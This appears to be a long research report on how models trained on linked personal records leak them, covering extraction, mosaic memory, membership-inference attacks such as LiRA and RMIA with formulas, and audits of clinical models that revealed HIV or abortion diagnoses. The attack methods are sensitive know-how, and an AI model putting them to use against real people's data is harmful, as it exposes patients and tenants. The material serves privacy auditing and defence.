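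If the 700,000 documents were a random sample, finding no cases would put the upper limit at about one document in 233,000. At that limit, a training set of a billion documents could still contain about 4,300 cases. An average over many documents can also hide very strong memorisation of a few. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 the opening words of the first Harry Potter book and asked them to continue. After repeated requests for more, Gemini's output contained 76.8% of the book almost word for word, and Grok's contained 70.3%. Most experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter appear all over the web, so this is better evidence about repeated text than about a single tenant's file.

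### Why linked records are a special case

Linked records contain a lot of repetition, but much of it is inexact. A referral, a clinic letter and a discharge summary may all contain the same sentence about a patient, with a different date or dose. Developers often delete repeated passages before training to reduce memorisation. A common method looks for 50 identical tokens in a row, so it can miss repeats that differ by a few small edits.

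In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested whether inexact copies strengthen memorisation. They planted invented passages of 100 tokens in a collection of books and fine-tuned a small model on the collection. They measured how well membership inference could separate the planted passages from similar ones left out. The AUC was 0.59 for passages planted once and 0.90 for those planted ten times. It was still 0.87 when each extra copy had four tokens changed.

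In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, a larger study of four models, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy of a text contributed to memorisation compared with an exact copy. A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced counted as 0.13 to 0.19. In one of the models, a copy with ten random tokens inserted after every 20 counted as 0.70. The altered copies also made extraction easier.

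Paraphrases contributed only 0.13 to 0.34 as much as an exact copy, and those that kept more of the original wording contributed more. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), an article from the researchers' university, reports that reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies, but the study's figures for paraphrases do not support that. For a hospital, sentences that staff copy from one letter to the next and edit slightly are probably a greater risk than two doctors describing the same illness in their own words.

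Mosaic memory is different from the mosaic effect. In these experiments, the model pieced together one passage from several imperfect copies of it and did not have to join different facts.

Inexact copies can also make counterfactual memorisation misleading. Meeus and colleagues included 100 records in the training data in five versions each, the original and four others with one token changed. The model reproduced these records much more closely than records with no near-copies, with an average overlap of 0.36 compared with 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet their average counterfactual memorisation score was lower, at 0.50 compared with 1.41, because leaving out one version made little difference when the model could learn almost the same text from the others.

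If Marta's address appears in a letter, a repair order and a case note, a tester who removes only the letter could wrongly conclude that the model hardly depends on her data. The tester needs to remove all three together.

### How one person's data affect what leaks about others

Adding or removing some people's records can change what a model reveals about other people. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from Enron, each once, into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from the web and counted the addresses in its output.

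A model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57 of them, and a model trained on all of them leaked 283. Part of the increase came from addresses in both training sets. In the most extreme comparison, adding other people's addresses made those already in the training set about 7.5 times as likely to leak.

When the researchers deleted every address the model had leaked and retrained it, the model leaked new ones. They had to repeat this four times before the same prompts produced no more addresses. Models retrained without any deletions leaked fewer new addresses, so the randomness of training does not fully explain the result. The original model had given the newly leaked addresses unusually high probabilities, which suggests that they were close to leaking from the start.

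Borkar and colleagues found 177 email addresses that a model did not leak at first but did leak after training on more text. When they removed text with matching names from the later training data, all but 10 stopped leaking. Email addresses share first names and company names, so the effect may be weaker for other kinds of personal data. Still, a housing office that trains an existing model on new files should also repeat its tests on the old ones.

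These side effects could distort the hospital test, in which one model trains on both the visit log and the timetable. Suppose a stray note in the log states a patient's diagnosis, but the model trained only on the log has memorised it too weakly to repeat it. If adding the timetable strengthened that memory, the joint gain would be positive even though the model had not combined the two sources. Comparing the result with the model trained on a false timetable would help to detect this.

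### Can an attacker tell which outputs are real?

Unlike a tester, an attacker usually can't compare an output with the true suffix. Al Sahili and colleagues tested whether membership scores could help an attacker choose among outputs. They took 1,000 passages that had each appeared once in GPT-Neo 1.3B's training data, generated 20 continuations of each and picked the one with the highest score. Using the probability the model gave to each continuation as the score, the pick was exactly right for 50.8% of passages. The best of ten more elaborate scores raised this only to 51.0%. Nearly half of the picks were wrong, even though the benchmark was designed to be fairly easy.

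The scores were more useful for deciding which picks to trust. The best score, which compares the probability of a continuation with and without its prefix, separated right picks from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.88, versus 0.83 for the model's probability alone. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong picks, it kept 41% of the right ones. An attacker who started with 500 right and 500 wrong picks would keep about 205 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so 89% of the remaining picks would be correct.

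In the fine-tuned models, the probability a model assigned to a phone number was enough on its own to separate real numbers from false ones with an AUC of 0.91, so an attacker could often tell which numbers were real without calling them.

Membership scores would probably be much less useful for facts that can only be inferred by combining sources. They estimate whether a piece of text was in the training data, and no training record contains the fact that Marta lives in a refuge. An attacker who relied on such a score might discard a correct inference as invented.

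### Boilerplate, failed extractions and inference

Some successful extractions disclose nothing, because a model can finish a sentence such as "Please contact the housing office if you have any" without having memorised anyone's letter. Hospital notes also contain many template sentences like this. The tester can estimate how many matches come from templates by running the same passages through a model that never trained on the records.

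*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that attackers cannot necessarily extract everything a model has memorised, so a failed extraction does not show that the model has forgotten the text. Another prompt might work, or the same prompt might work after further training.

No record states a combined-source fact, so the tester has no true suffix to compare with the model's output. An extraction test can show only whether the model will repeat the separate pieces, such as Marta's address and the list of funded flats. To find out whether the model has joined them, the tester still needs models trained on different selections of the files.

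## What does membership inference show, and for whom?

A model may respond slightly differently to Marta's file because it was trained on it, even if it never repeats a word of the file. Membership inference uses that difference to infer whether her file was in the training data. The attack does not recover the file's contents, so what it reveals about her depends on what the people in the training data have in common.

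### When membership is the secret

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues warned in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) that learning that a patient's record was used to train a model for a disease can reveal that the patient has that disease. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that analyse tissue samples, and concludes that EU data protection law makes the providers of these models responsible for reducing the risk.

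Membership reveals much less when the training data cover nearly everyone. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that an attack on a model trained on a full national census would be pointless, because everybody is a member. It argues that an attack threatens privacy only if it substantially changes what the attacker believes about a person. An attacker searching a whole city for the few people in a cancer study would need a very low false-positive rate to meet that condition.

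Linking records can make membership in a training set sensitive when it was not before. Suppose the housing office trains a model only on tenants whose addresses match the grants list. Everyone in the training data then lives in a refuge, so a membership attack would reveal that Marta does too. The attack would work even if the model could not combine two facts, because the office would already have combined them when it chose whom to include.

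When the people in the training data have no sensitive trait in common, a successful membership inference attack is mainly a sign that the model has memorised something about a record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), which includes a membership test in its suite for health-record models, warns that detecting membership does not by itself indicate a privacy risk.

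### The likelihood-ratio attack

The simplest attack flags a record if the model's loss on it is low. This causes many false positives, because some records are easy for any model to predict. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, corrects for this by estimating how models perform on the same record with and without training on it.

The attacker trains many reference models on data similar to the target model's, including the record in about half of them. The attacker then gives the record to each model and notes its confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the correct answer. Probabilities bunch together near 0 and 1, so the attacker spreads them out with a standard conversion:

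logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

After this step, the values in each group roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it, then checks which curve better fits the target model's confidence.

Suppose models trained without a particular chest X-ray showing pneumonia give it an average logit of 1 (a probability of 73%), models trained with it give it an average of 3 (95%), and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. A logit of 3 from the target model is then 7.4 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training data. A logit of 2 is equally likely either way, so the attacker learns nothing from it.

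LiRA can require more than 100 reference models. The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), which Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri published in 2024, needs only one or two because it also compares the record with other records. The attacker divides the target model's probability for the X-ray by the reference model's, and does the same for several hundred similar X-rays. The score is the share of those X-rays with a clearly lower ratio. For example, if the target model gives a probability of 95% and the reference model gives 73%, the ratio is 1.3. If 480 of 500 other X-rays have clearly lower ratios, the score is 0.96. The attacker does not need to know which of the other X-rays were in the training data.

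Knolle and colleagues tried RMIA on two public chest X-ray models, one trained on images from Stanford and the other on images from a Boston hospital. They used a third public model as the only reference, so they did not have to train a model themselves. With 25,000 X-rays from each hospital, the AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65.

However, all the members in each test came from one hospital and all the non-members from the other. A model is often more confident about images from the hospital that supplied its training data, including images that were not used in training, so the attack's scores may partly reflect which hospital an image came from. The researchers accept that these scores are not comparable with those from a random split, but they expect real attackers to face similar differences between members and non-members.

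### Benchmarks that confused age with membership

The same problem affected much of the early evidence on language models. Developers often keep their training data secret, so researchers had to guess which texts a model had been trained on. One widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, counts Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles written after 2023 as non-members. Another, BookMIA, compares famous books with books published after 2023. An attack can do well on both by telling old text from new. A model trained in 2022 would assign a low probability to the text of an article about a 2023 election even if it had memorised nothing.

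Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that attacks reached AUCs of about 0.8 on benchmarks where members and non-members differ in ways other than membership. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed that methods that never used the model could do better than the attacks. In tests without such differences, the attacks often barely beat guessing.

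In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark from two versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later. They kept only pairs whose wording differed noticeably and whose lengths differed by no more than 20%. This design removes most of the difference in topic, but a newer version may still mention recent events. The researchers also had to assume that the older version was in the training data.

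A hospital would make the same mistake if it compared patients in the training data with patients who arrived after training ended. A new drug or a redesigned form alone could distinguish the two groups.

### Language models trained from scratch

Hayes and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own language models. They trained more than 4,000, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a collection of web text. They then ran LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack.

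In the most realistic setting, each model trained on its data once, and a standard rule set the amount of text according to the model's size. The attack's AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, so it worked but was unreliable. Larger models were not consistently more exposed. The highest AUC came from a model with 85 million parameters, while the largest model's was 0.553. When all the models trained on the same amount of text, however, the attack found more members in the larger ones.

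More reference models would probably not have helped much, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by 0.2%. Repeating the training data had a much larger effect. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. Another model reached 0.797 after ten passes. An organisation that fine-tunes a model on a small set of case notes may well make several passes over them.

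The results for individual texts were unstable. The attack had close to a 50% chance of recognising many of the texts in the training data, and the chance varied between training runs by about 14 percentage points on average. Longer texts and those used late in training were easier to detect.

The team also checked whether the texts most exposed to the attack were easy to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. Even the easiest of these to extract had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each attempt, so an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attack can therefore show that a model was trained on a text even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. This offers the housing office limited reassurance, because the test required 50 correct tokens in a row and a flat number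 is much shorter.

### Fine-tuned language models

Attacks on fine-tuned models can do much better. The attacker often has access to a good reference model, since the developer may have started from a model that anyone can download.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the two models only at the words where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. Where the guess is right, both models usually give the correct word a high probability, which reveals little. Where it is wrong, training on the text still tends to raise the correct word's probability. The score adds up these changes, using the logarithms of the probabilities:

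score = total of the increases ÷ total of the decreases

If fine-tuning raised the values for some of these words by 12 in total and lowered the values for others by 3, the score is 4.

The researchers also tested how much the fine-tuning method matters. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. The table shows how many members the attack found at a false-positive rate of 1% on the same collection of news articles.

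| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA reduced the exposure greatly but did not always keep it low. On a different collection of news articles, the attack found 46.7% of the members when Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned with LoRA.

In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) used a similar attack on models fine-tuned with clinical notes. The attack takes the words the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probabilities and counts how many the original model gave even lower ones. They tested three small models on two collections of notes, holding back half of each collection for comparison. The best AUC was 0.73 for a collection of synthetic notes and 0.88 for the other collection. With Llama 3.2 1B, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 8% of the members in the synthetic collection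 and 43% in the other.

A simpler attack that compares the two models' probabilities for the whole note was almost as good on the second collection, with a best AUC of 0.87. Most of the exposure therefore came from the fine-tuning and did not depend on a sophisticated attack. But both Jawad's and Ilić's methods require the probability of each word in the text, which an operator can withhold.

### Measuring the risk for each patient

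All these results are averages over many texts. Knolle and colleagues measured the risk for each patient separately, using seven collections of clinical data.

| Collection | Records | Patients | Records per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency department records | 201,213 | 2.1 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 5.8 |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | 18.5 |
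| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 3.5 |
| FairVision | 28,542 eye images | 28,542 | 1 |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 heart recordings (ECGs) | 18,869 | 1.2 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 images of skin conditions | Unknown | Assumed to be 1 |

For each collection, the team trained 200 models to make a diagnosis or a similar prediction. They trained each model on a random half of the patients, so each patient was in the training data of about 100 models. The team included or excluded all of a patient's records together. In early experiments they had split the records individually, which underestimated the risk for patients with several similar records. Near-copies of a text had similarly hidden memorisation in Meeus and colleagues' experiments.

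The researchers then calculated an AUC for each record from the two groups of logits:

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are those for the other models, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the pneumonia X-ray, the formula gives Φ(2 ÷ √2), or 0.92, the probability that a model trained on the X-ray is more confident about it than a model that was not. If a patient had several records, the team used the highest AUC among them.

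The attack did little better than guessing when run in the usual way, on all the records together. Yet every collection had a small group of highly exposed patients, some with AUCs close to 1. The average true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate did not adequately reveal their exposure either. In the emergency department data, some patients remained highly exposed when the attacker knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

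More powerful models exposed many more patients. With the skin images, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or higher for the smallest model. The share rose to 1 in 10,000 for a larger model of the same type, then to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 for two versions of a newer design. Those two versions differed mainly in image size, with the second using images twice as wide and twice as tall. Finer detail in the images may therefore explain the last and largest increase better than the number of parameters does. The researchers want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model, according to the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026).

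Some groups were overrepresented in the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency department data, the share of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, was 126% higher in these records than in the whole collection. The share was 31% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for patients with cancer. Among mammograms, images with findings suspicious for cancer had almost 13 times their overall share, although the models were trained only to predict breast density, without tumour labels.

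Most of the heavily over-represented groups contributed less than 20% of a collection's records, which suggests that models memorise unusual cases more, but the link with group size was only weak to moderate. The statistical tests treated every record as independent, although the women in the mammogram data had more than 18 images each on average, so a few highly exposed women could account for part of the difference. If rarity increases the risk, linking could raise it further, because each added source gives a person's record more details that few others share.

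Knolle and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy, which sets an upper limit on the AUC for any one record. Stronger protection lowered the scores, but at an epsilon of 1 some patients' scores exceeded the limit. The researchers had expected this, because the guarantee covered single records and many patients had several. A guarantee covering all of a patient's records together would prevent this.

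### Does using the highest score exaggerate the risk?

A patient with 18 mammograms has 18 chances to get a high score, even if only by luck. With 100 models in each group, an AUC estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. If a model had memorised nothing and the errors for different records were independent, the higher of two estimates would average 0.52, the highest of six 0.55, and the highest of 18 about 0.57. Similar images from one patient probably have similar errors, which would make this increase smaller.

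Taking the maximum therefore raises scores for people with more records, but the effect is far too small to explain the worst cases, since an AUC of 0.95 is 11 standard errors above 0.5. The skin images are the clearest evidence, because the researchers treated each one as a separate patient and so did not take a maximum. The comparisons between groups are also unaffected, since they used the scores of individual records. Luck could matter more at an epsilon of 1, where the privacy limit is low enough that the highest of many noisy estimates might exceed it.

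The maximum also applies to an attacker who has the patient's most revealing record. An attacker with a single mammogram would usually do worse, while one with all of them might do better than the maximum by combining the evidence. If the attack had an AUC of 0.60 on each of nine records and the errors were independent, averaging the nine scores would raise the AUC to 0.78. *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021) found that averaging over a patient's records increased the measured leakage, and that averaging over all of them increased it more than averaging over one hospital admission.

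A tester can measure the effect of luck by dividing the 200 models into two groups at random, ignoring which patients they trained on, and taking each patient's highest score again. Reporting separate results for people with one record, a few records and many would also help. This is especially important with linked data, because people who use more services will have more records.

### Recognising a person from a later record

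An attacker might not need a record from the training data. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, divided patients' records by date. They trained 200 models on the earlier records, again using a random half of the patients for each model, and tested them on the later ones. Some predictions changed significantly depending on whether the patient's earlier records were in the training data.

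In the emergency department data, random forest models showed a significant change for 2.25% of the later records, compared with 93.5% of the records used in training. Two other types of model showed far fewer changes. In a large collection of ECGs, some of the affected recordings were made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. As a check, the researchers divided the models at random, and no record showed a significant change.

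Detecting these changes took about 100 models in each group, so an attacker with access to only one model would find it much harder. But the result suggests that one of a person's records can reveal that a model was trained on another of their records. For example, a repair request that Marta sends next year might show that the housing office used her old file to train its model.

### Testing for a person or a single detail

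Most attacks on language models test whether a particular passage was in the training data, but someone looking for Marta may not have a passage from her file. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) considers an attacker who knows only what a person's records tend to look like, such as the usual weight and blood pressure, and wants to know whether any of that person's records were in the training data.

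Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether a person appears in a model's training data. They give the model a name and 20 related names or other details, ask who the person is, and repeat the question with the details reordered or some left out. A program then measures how similar the answers are, since a model trained on text about the person should answer consistently. On OpenLLaMA 7B, the best AUC for people was 0.97. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it would work through an ordinary chat window.

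The comparison makes this result hard to interpret. The members were people with Wikipedia pages, and the clues about them came from those pages. The researchers invented the non-members by joining halves of two real names, and took each clue from a different, unrelated page. Clues about a real person fit together, so a model might answer more consistently about that person even if it had never trained on the page. The method also assumes that a model won't give consistent facts about someone who wasn't in its training data, but Staufer and colleagues found that several models gave confident answers about invented names. A fairer test would use real people whose pages the developer had left out of training.

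Other tests focus on one detail. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025), in *EL-MIA*, took sentences containing personal information and replaced a single item, such as a phone number, with another of the same type. Their attack has to work out which version was in the training data. It compares how well the model predicts the true version with how well it predicts versions containing five similar alternatives:

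score = log(probability with the candidate) − log(average probability with the alternatives)

The attack worked best when it scored only the text that followed the item.

The team trained models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters on the original sentences. After one pass, the best AUC was 0.64 when the false items were new to the model and 0.61 when they came from other training sentences. The lower figure is more useful for judging whether the model links an item to a particular person, because in that test the attack can't succeed just by detecting that the model has seen the item. Rosenblatt and colleagues' test of medical terms lacked this comparison. The AUCs rose with more passes over the data.

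Items with few possible values, such as a person's sex, were among the easiest to detect. The model may have inferred some of them from the rest of the sentence, so a tester should run the same comparison on the model as it was before training.

The housing office could use this method to check whether a model has learned each half of the join. It could compare the probability of "Flat 3" in a sentence giving Marta's address with the probabilities of other flats on Mill Lane, then do the same for the flat's use. It could also test "refuge" against other kinds of housing in the sentence "Marta Lind lives in a …". If neither file contains that sentence or an equivalent, a high score can't come from a memorised statement. A high score that appeared only in models trained on both files would be evidence of a join. Balesni and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared the right city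 with a wrong one.

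## What have audits of models trained on patient records found?

Two research teams have published detailed audits of models trained on records that follow the same patients over time. One model was trained on lists of hospital codes, and ordinary medical patterns could explain most of what it revealed. The other was trained on doctors' notes. When given a patient's name, date of birth and details of a recent appointment, it often revealed that the patient had HIV or a past abortion.

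### Six tests of a model trained on hospital codes

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Sana Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, which reads a patient's codes for diagnoses, drugs and lab tests and predicts the next ones. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. The team assumed that an attacker could only send prompts. Depending on the test, the prompt was empty, gave basic facts such as the patient's age, or included the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record.

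| Test | What the tester feeds in | What counts as a warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, trajectory | Part of a record | Predicted codes closely match the real ones | Longer prompts gave closer matches |
| T2, sensitivity | Part of a record, without codes directly related to the diagnosis | The model predicts the diagnosis in over 30% of attempts | Some warnings, mostly with long prompts |
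| T3, probing | The model's internal summary of a record | A classifier can read a diagnosis from the summary | AUCs of 0.50 to 0.57 |
| T4, membership | Up to 1,024 tokens of a record | Scores differ between training patients and others | No significant difference |
| T5, perturbation | A prompt that gave a warning in T2, with a personal detail changed | The prediction disappears | Varied between patients |
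| T6, subgroups | Age and a rare code, or records of people over 85 | As in T2 | Two warnings for rare codes, none for over-85s |

T1 measures how much the predicted codes and their timing would have to change to match the real record. The closest matches were short runs of routine lab tests, usually with normal results, so a close match is a poor indicator of harm.

T2 looks for harmful predictions directly. The table shows its AUCs for three groups of diagnoses.

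| Diagnosis | Basic facts only | 10 codes | 20 codes | 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease, such as HIV or hepatitis | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Mental illness | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Few patients passed the 30% threshold. With 50 codes, the test flagged 11% of the patients who had a mental illness, and 72% of those flags were correct. It flagged 2% of the patients who had an infectious disease, and 41% of those flags were correct.

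These results could come from medical reasoning. One flagged record included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, which a doctor might also have suspected. The model also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of attempts when the prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short visit to the emergency department. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no clear medical clue in that prompt, although heavy drinking is a common cause of falls. They did not report T2 results for patients left out of training, which would have shown how well the model could guess.

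The two rare codes flagged in T6 have a similar problem. One was for sedative dependence and the other for a mild manic episode, so the prompt already contained something close to the sensitive diagnosis.

It is also debatable whether a 50-code prompt is a realistic attack. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on the study, argued in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that someone who already has a dozen dated lab results has little reason to attack a model for more. This argument is weaker for linked records. A laboratory worker may see a patient's test results but have no access to the psychiatric file, and a model trained on both could reveal information from that file. Attackers may also hold stolen parts of patients' records. MIT News reports that the US health department recorded 747 large breaches of health data in 24 months.

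### Does changing a patient's age reveal memorisation?

The T5 test is meant to distinguish memorisation from medical reasoning. The tester changes a personal detail in the prompt, such as the patient's age, and nothing else. If the sensitive prediction disappears, the tester counts it as memorised, because the model seems to have matched the original prompt to a particular person.

The team checked this on a toy model built to produce the digit 9 whenever a sequence began with 0 and 1, which it did every time. When they changed the first digit, a 9 appeared in only about 2.5% of sequences. T5 can therefore detect a memory that depends on the exact detail the tester changes.

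The results for real patients are harder to interpret. For one patient, EHRMamba2 predicted hepatitis C at a range of similar ages. For another, the predicted probability of alcohol abuse fell as the age in the prompt rose. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that the model had learned how alcohol abuse varies with age. Under their rule for T5, a large shift after a small change in age indicates memorisation, but a learned age pattern could also produce such a shift. If doctors in the training data rarely recorded alcohol abuse after a certain age, the prediction could drop sharply at that age for any patient.

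T5 can also miss memorisation. Ten codes may be enough to identify a patient, so a model could recognise them even when given the wrong age.

A tester could run the same altered prompts through a reference model trained without that patient's record. If both models' predictions change with age in the same way, the pattern probably came from other people's records. If only the audited model's prediction peaks at the patient's real age, the patient's own record is a more likely source.

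### Comparing patients inside and outside the training data

In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that T2 lacked. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on the codes of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and held out other patients.

Longer prompts again improved predictions, but they helped almost as much for patients the model had never seen as for patients in its training data. When the model had to reproduce 100 tokens from the middle of a record, its accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients.

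The team then tested whether the model leaked diagnoses of depression. They prompted it with the shortest opening that distinguished each patient's record from all others in the training data, and generated 20 continuations. At the model's best point in training, 16.4% of continuations mentioned depression for training patients who had it, compared with 16.8% for similar patients left out of training. The figure was 11.0% even for training patients with no recorded depression. The short prompts contained few medical clues, and some diagnoses may have appeared too late in the record for the 1,000-token continuations to reach.

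In another experiment, the team added a canary to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model. The canary was a random letter, A or B, which a model cannot guess from medical patterns. The AUC was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the others. The same test gave an AUC of 1.0 on a model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients, so the test can detect strong memorisation.

The full-size model had therefore memorised only a little about its patients, and the attacker would need almost the whole record to ask it for the letter. A few people can still be badly exposed when the average is this low, as Knolle and colleagues found with other clinical models.

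### What attackers with different knowledge can learn from notes

Doctors' notes contain much more detail than codes. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that anyone can download, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients. The notes came from 192 small family practices in the United States and covered 2019 to 2025. The team included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to estimate how bad a leak could be.

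The audit covered six diagnoses: abortion, anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression, HIV and post-traumatic stress disorder. For each, the team chose 400 patients:

- 100 in the training data with the diagnosis
- 100 in the training data without it
- 100 left out of training with the diagnosis
- 100 left out of training without it

Patients in the training data were matched with patients outside it on age, sex and number of notes, so guesses based on these facts should be about equally accurate for both groups.

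The prompts represented six levels of knowledge, starting with facts that an acquaintance might know. The team removed from the prompts any drugs that would reveal the diagnosis. When a prompt included part of a note that mentioned the diagnosis, they excluded that patient. The table shows the average AUC for training patients across the six diagnoses, and how far it exceeded the average for patients left out of training.

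| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Average AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, job and number of children | An acquaintance | 0.53 | 0.000 |
| The same facts and the patient's name | An acquaintance | 0.57 | 0.020 |
| The same facts, name and some medicines | A pharmacist or carer | 0.59 | 0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, and the date, doctor and location of the last visit | Billing staff, a relative or anyone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.74 | 0.223 |
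| Appointment details and the reason for the visit | Someone with part of the note | 0.72 | Below 0.223 |
| Appointment details, reason and history of the illness | Someone with more of the note | 0.71 | Below 0.223 |

The model did little better than chance when given only public facts. Adding appointment details improved its results greatly, especially for abortion (AUC 0.91) and HIV (0.82). For patients left out of training, the AUCs were about 0.62 and 0.50, so most of the model's success came from training on the patients' notes. Depression was much harder to recover (AUC 0.58). Nearly half of the training patients had it, so the model may have mentioned depression often regardless of whose note it was writing.

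The matching was imperfect, as the patients with HIV in the training data had a noticeably different mix of men and women from those left out. But within each half, patients with and without HIV had a similar mix, so guessing HIV status from sex would not have produced a high AUC.

The jump at the fourth level may come partly from the format of the prompts, not just the extra knowledge. The training notes began with the patient's name, date of birth and visit details, and the prompts at this level followed the same format. The prompts at the first three levels listed facts about the patient and ended with the words "patient note:". An attacker with an appointment reminder would know the right facts but might not know how the practice formats its notes. Testing the same details in a different format would show how much the format matters.

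### How many patients did the model expose?

The AUC covers only outputs that indicated whether the patient had the diagnosis. With appointment details, these were the outputs for 62 of the 200 training patients in the HIV test and 76 of the 200 in the abortion test. The other outputs either did not mention the diagnosis or mentioned it without making clear whether the patient had it, such as in a family history.

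The published rates make it possible to work out roughly what happened. Of the 62 patients in the HIV score, 49 had HIV and 13 did not. The model said that 31 of the 49 had it, and made no false claims about the 13. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the success rates in the two groups:

AUC = (31/49 + 13/13) ÷ 2 = 0.82

About 91 of the 200 training patients had HIV, and the model exposed around a third of them. For abortion, it exposed about 58 of 101 patients (57%) and made about one false claim. These figures come from one attempt per patient, using the model's most probable output. An attacker who varied the prompt might expose more people.

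An attacker searching a larger population might find the model's claims about HIV less reliable. The model made no false claims about the roughly 109 training patients without HIV in the test, so its false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%. Only 0.9% of patients in the full training population had HIV. Among 1,000 patients from that population, the model would correctly name about three people with HIV, and at the highest false-positive rate it would wrongly name about 27 others.

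The audit would have greatly overstated the leakage if the team had relied only on GPT-5, another language model, to decide whether each output revealed a diagnosis. When a person checked 300 of GPT-5's decisions, 19 of the 51 positive ones were wrong, mostly because it had treated symptoms as proof. The team then reviewed 1,084 positive decisions that rested on symptoms alone and overturned 890.

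### Template text and copied notes

Ronaghi and colleagues also measured how much text the model copied. They counted a token as memorised if it belonged to a run of at least 30 tokens that also appeared in the patient's training notes. On average, 4.8% of the output was memorised when prompts contained public facts, compared with 85.6% for the most detailed prompts.

When the prompt included appointment details, 95.9% of outputs contained some memorised text. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes, although the prompt described only the latest visit. In 28.7% of the memorised passages, the model joined text from different notes without a break.

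Much of the memorised text was harmless. About 36% of the memorised tokens came from templates, such as "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". In the section that lists symptoms by body system, the share was about 87.5%. About 45% of memorised passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of over 8,000 patients.

Passages specific to one patient were more worrying because doctors often copy text from a patient's last note into the next, which gives the model repeated chances to learn it. Of the revealing passages that appeared in only one patient's notes, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes.

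### Does stitching notes together count as a mosaic effect?

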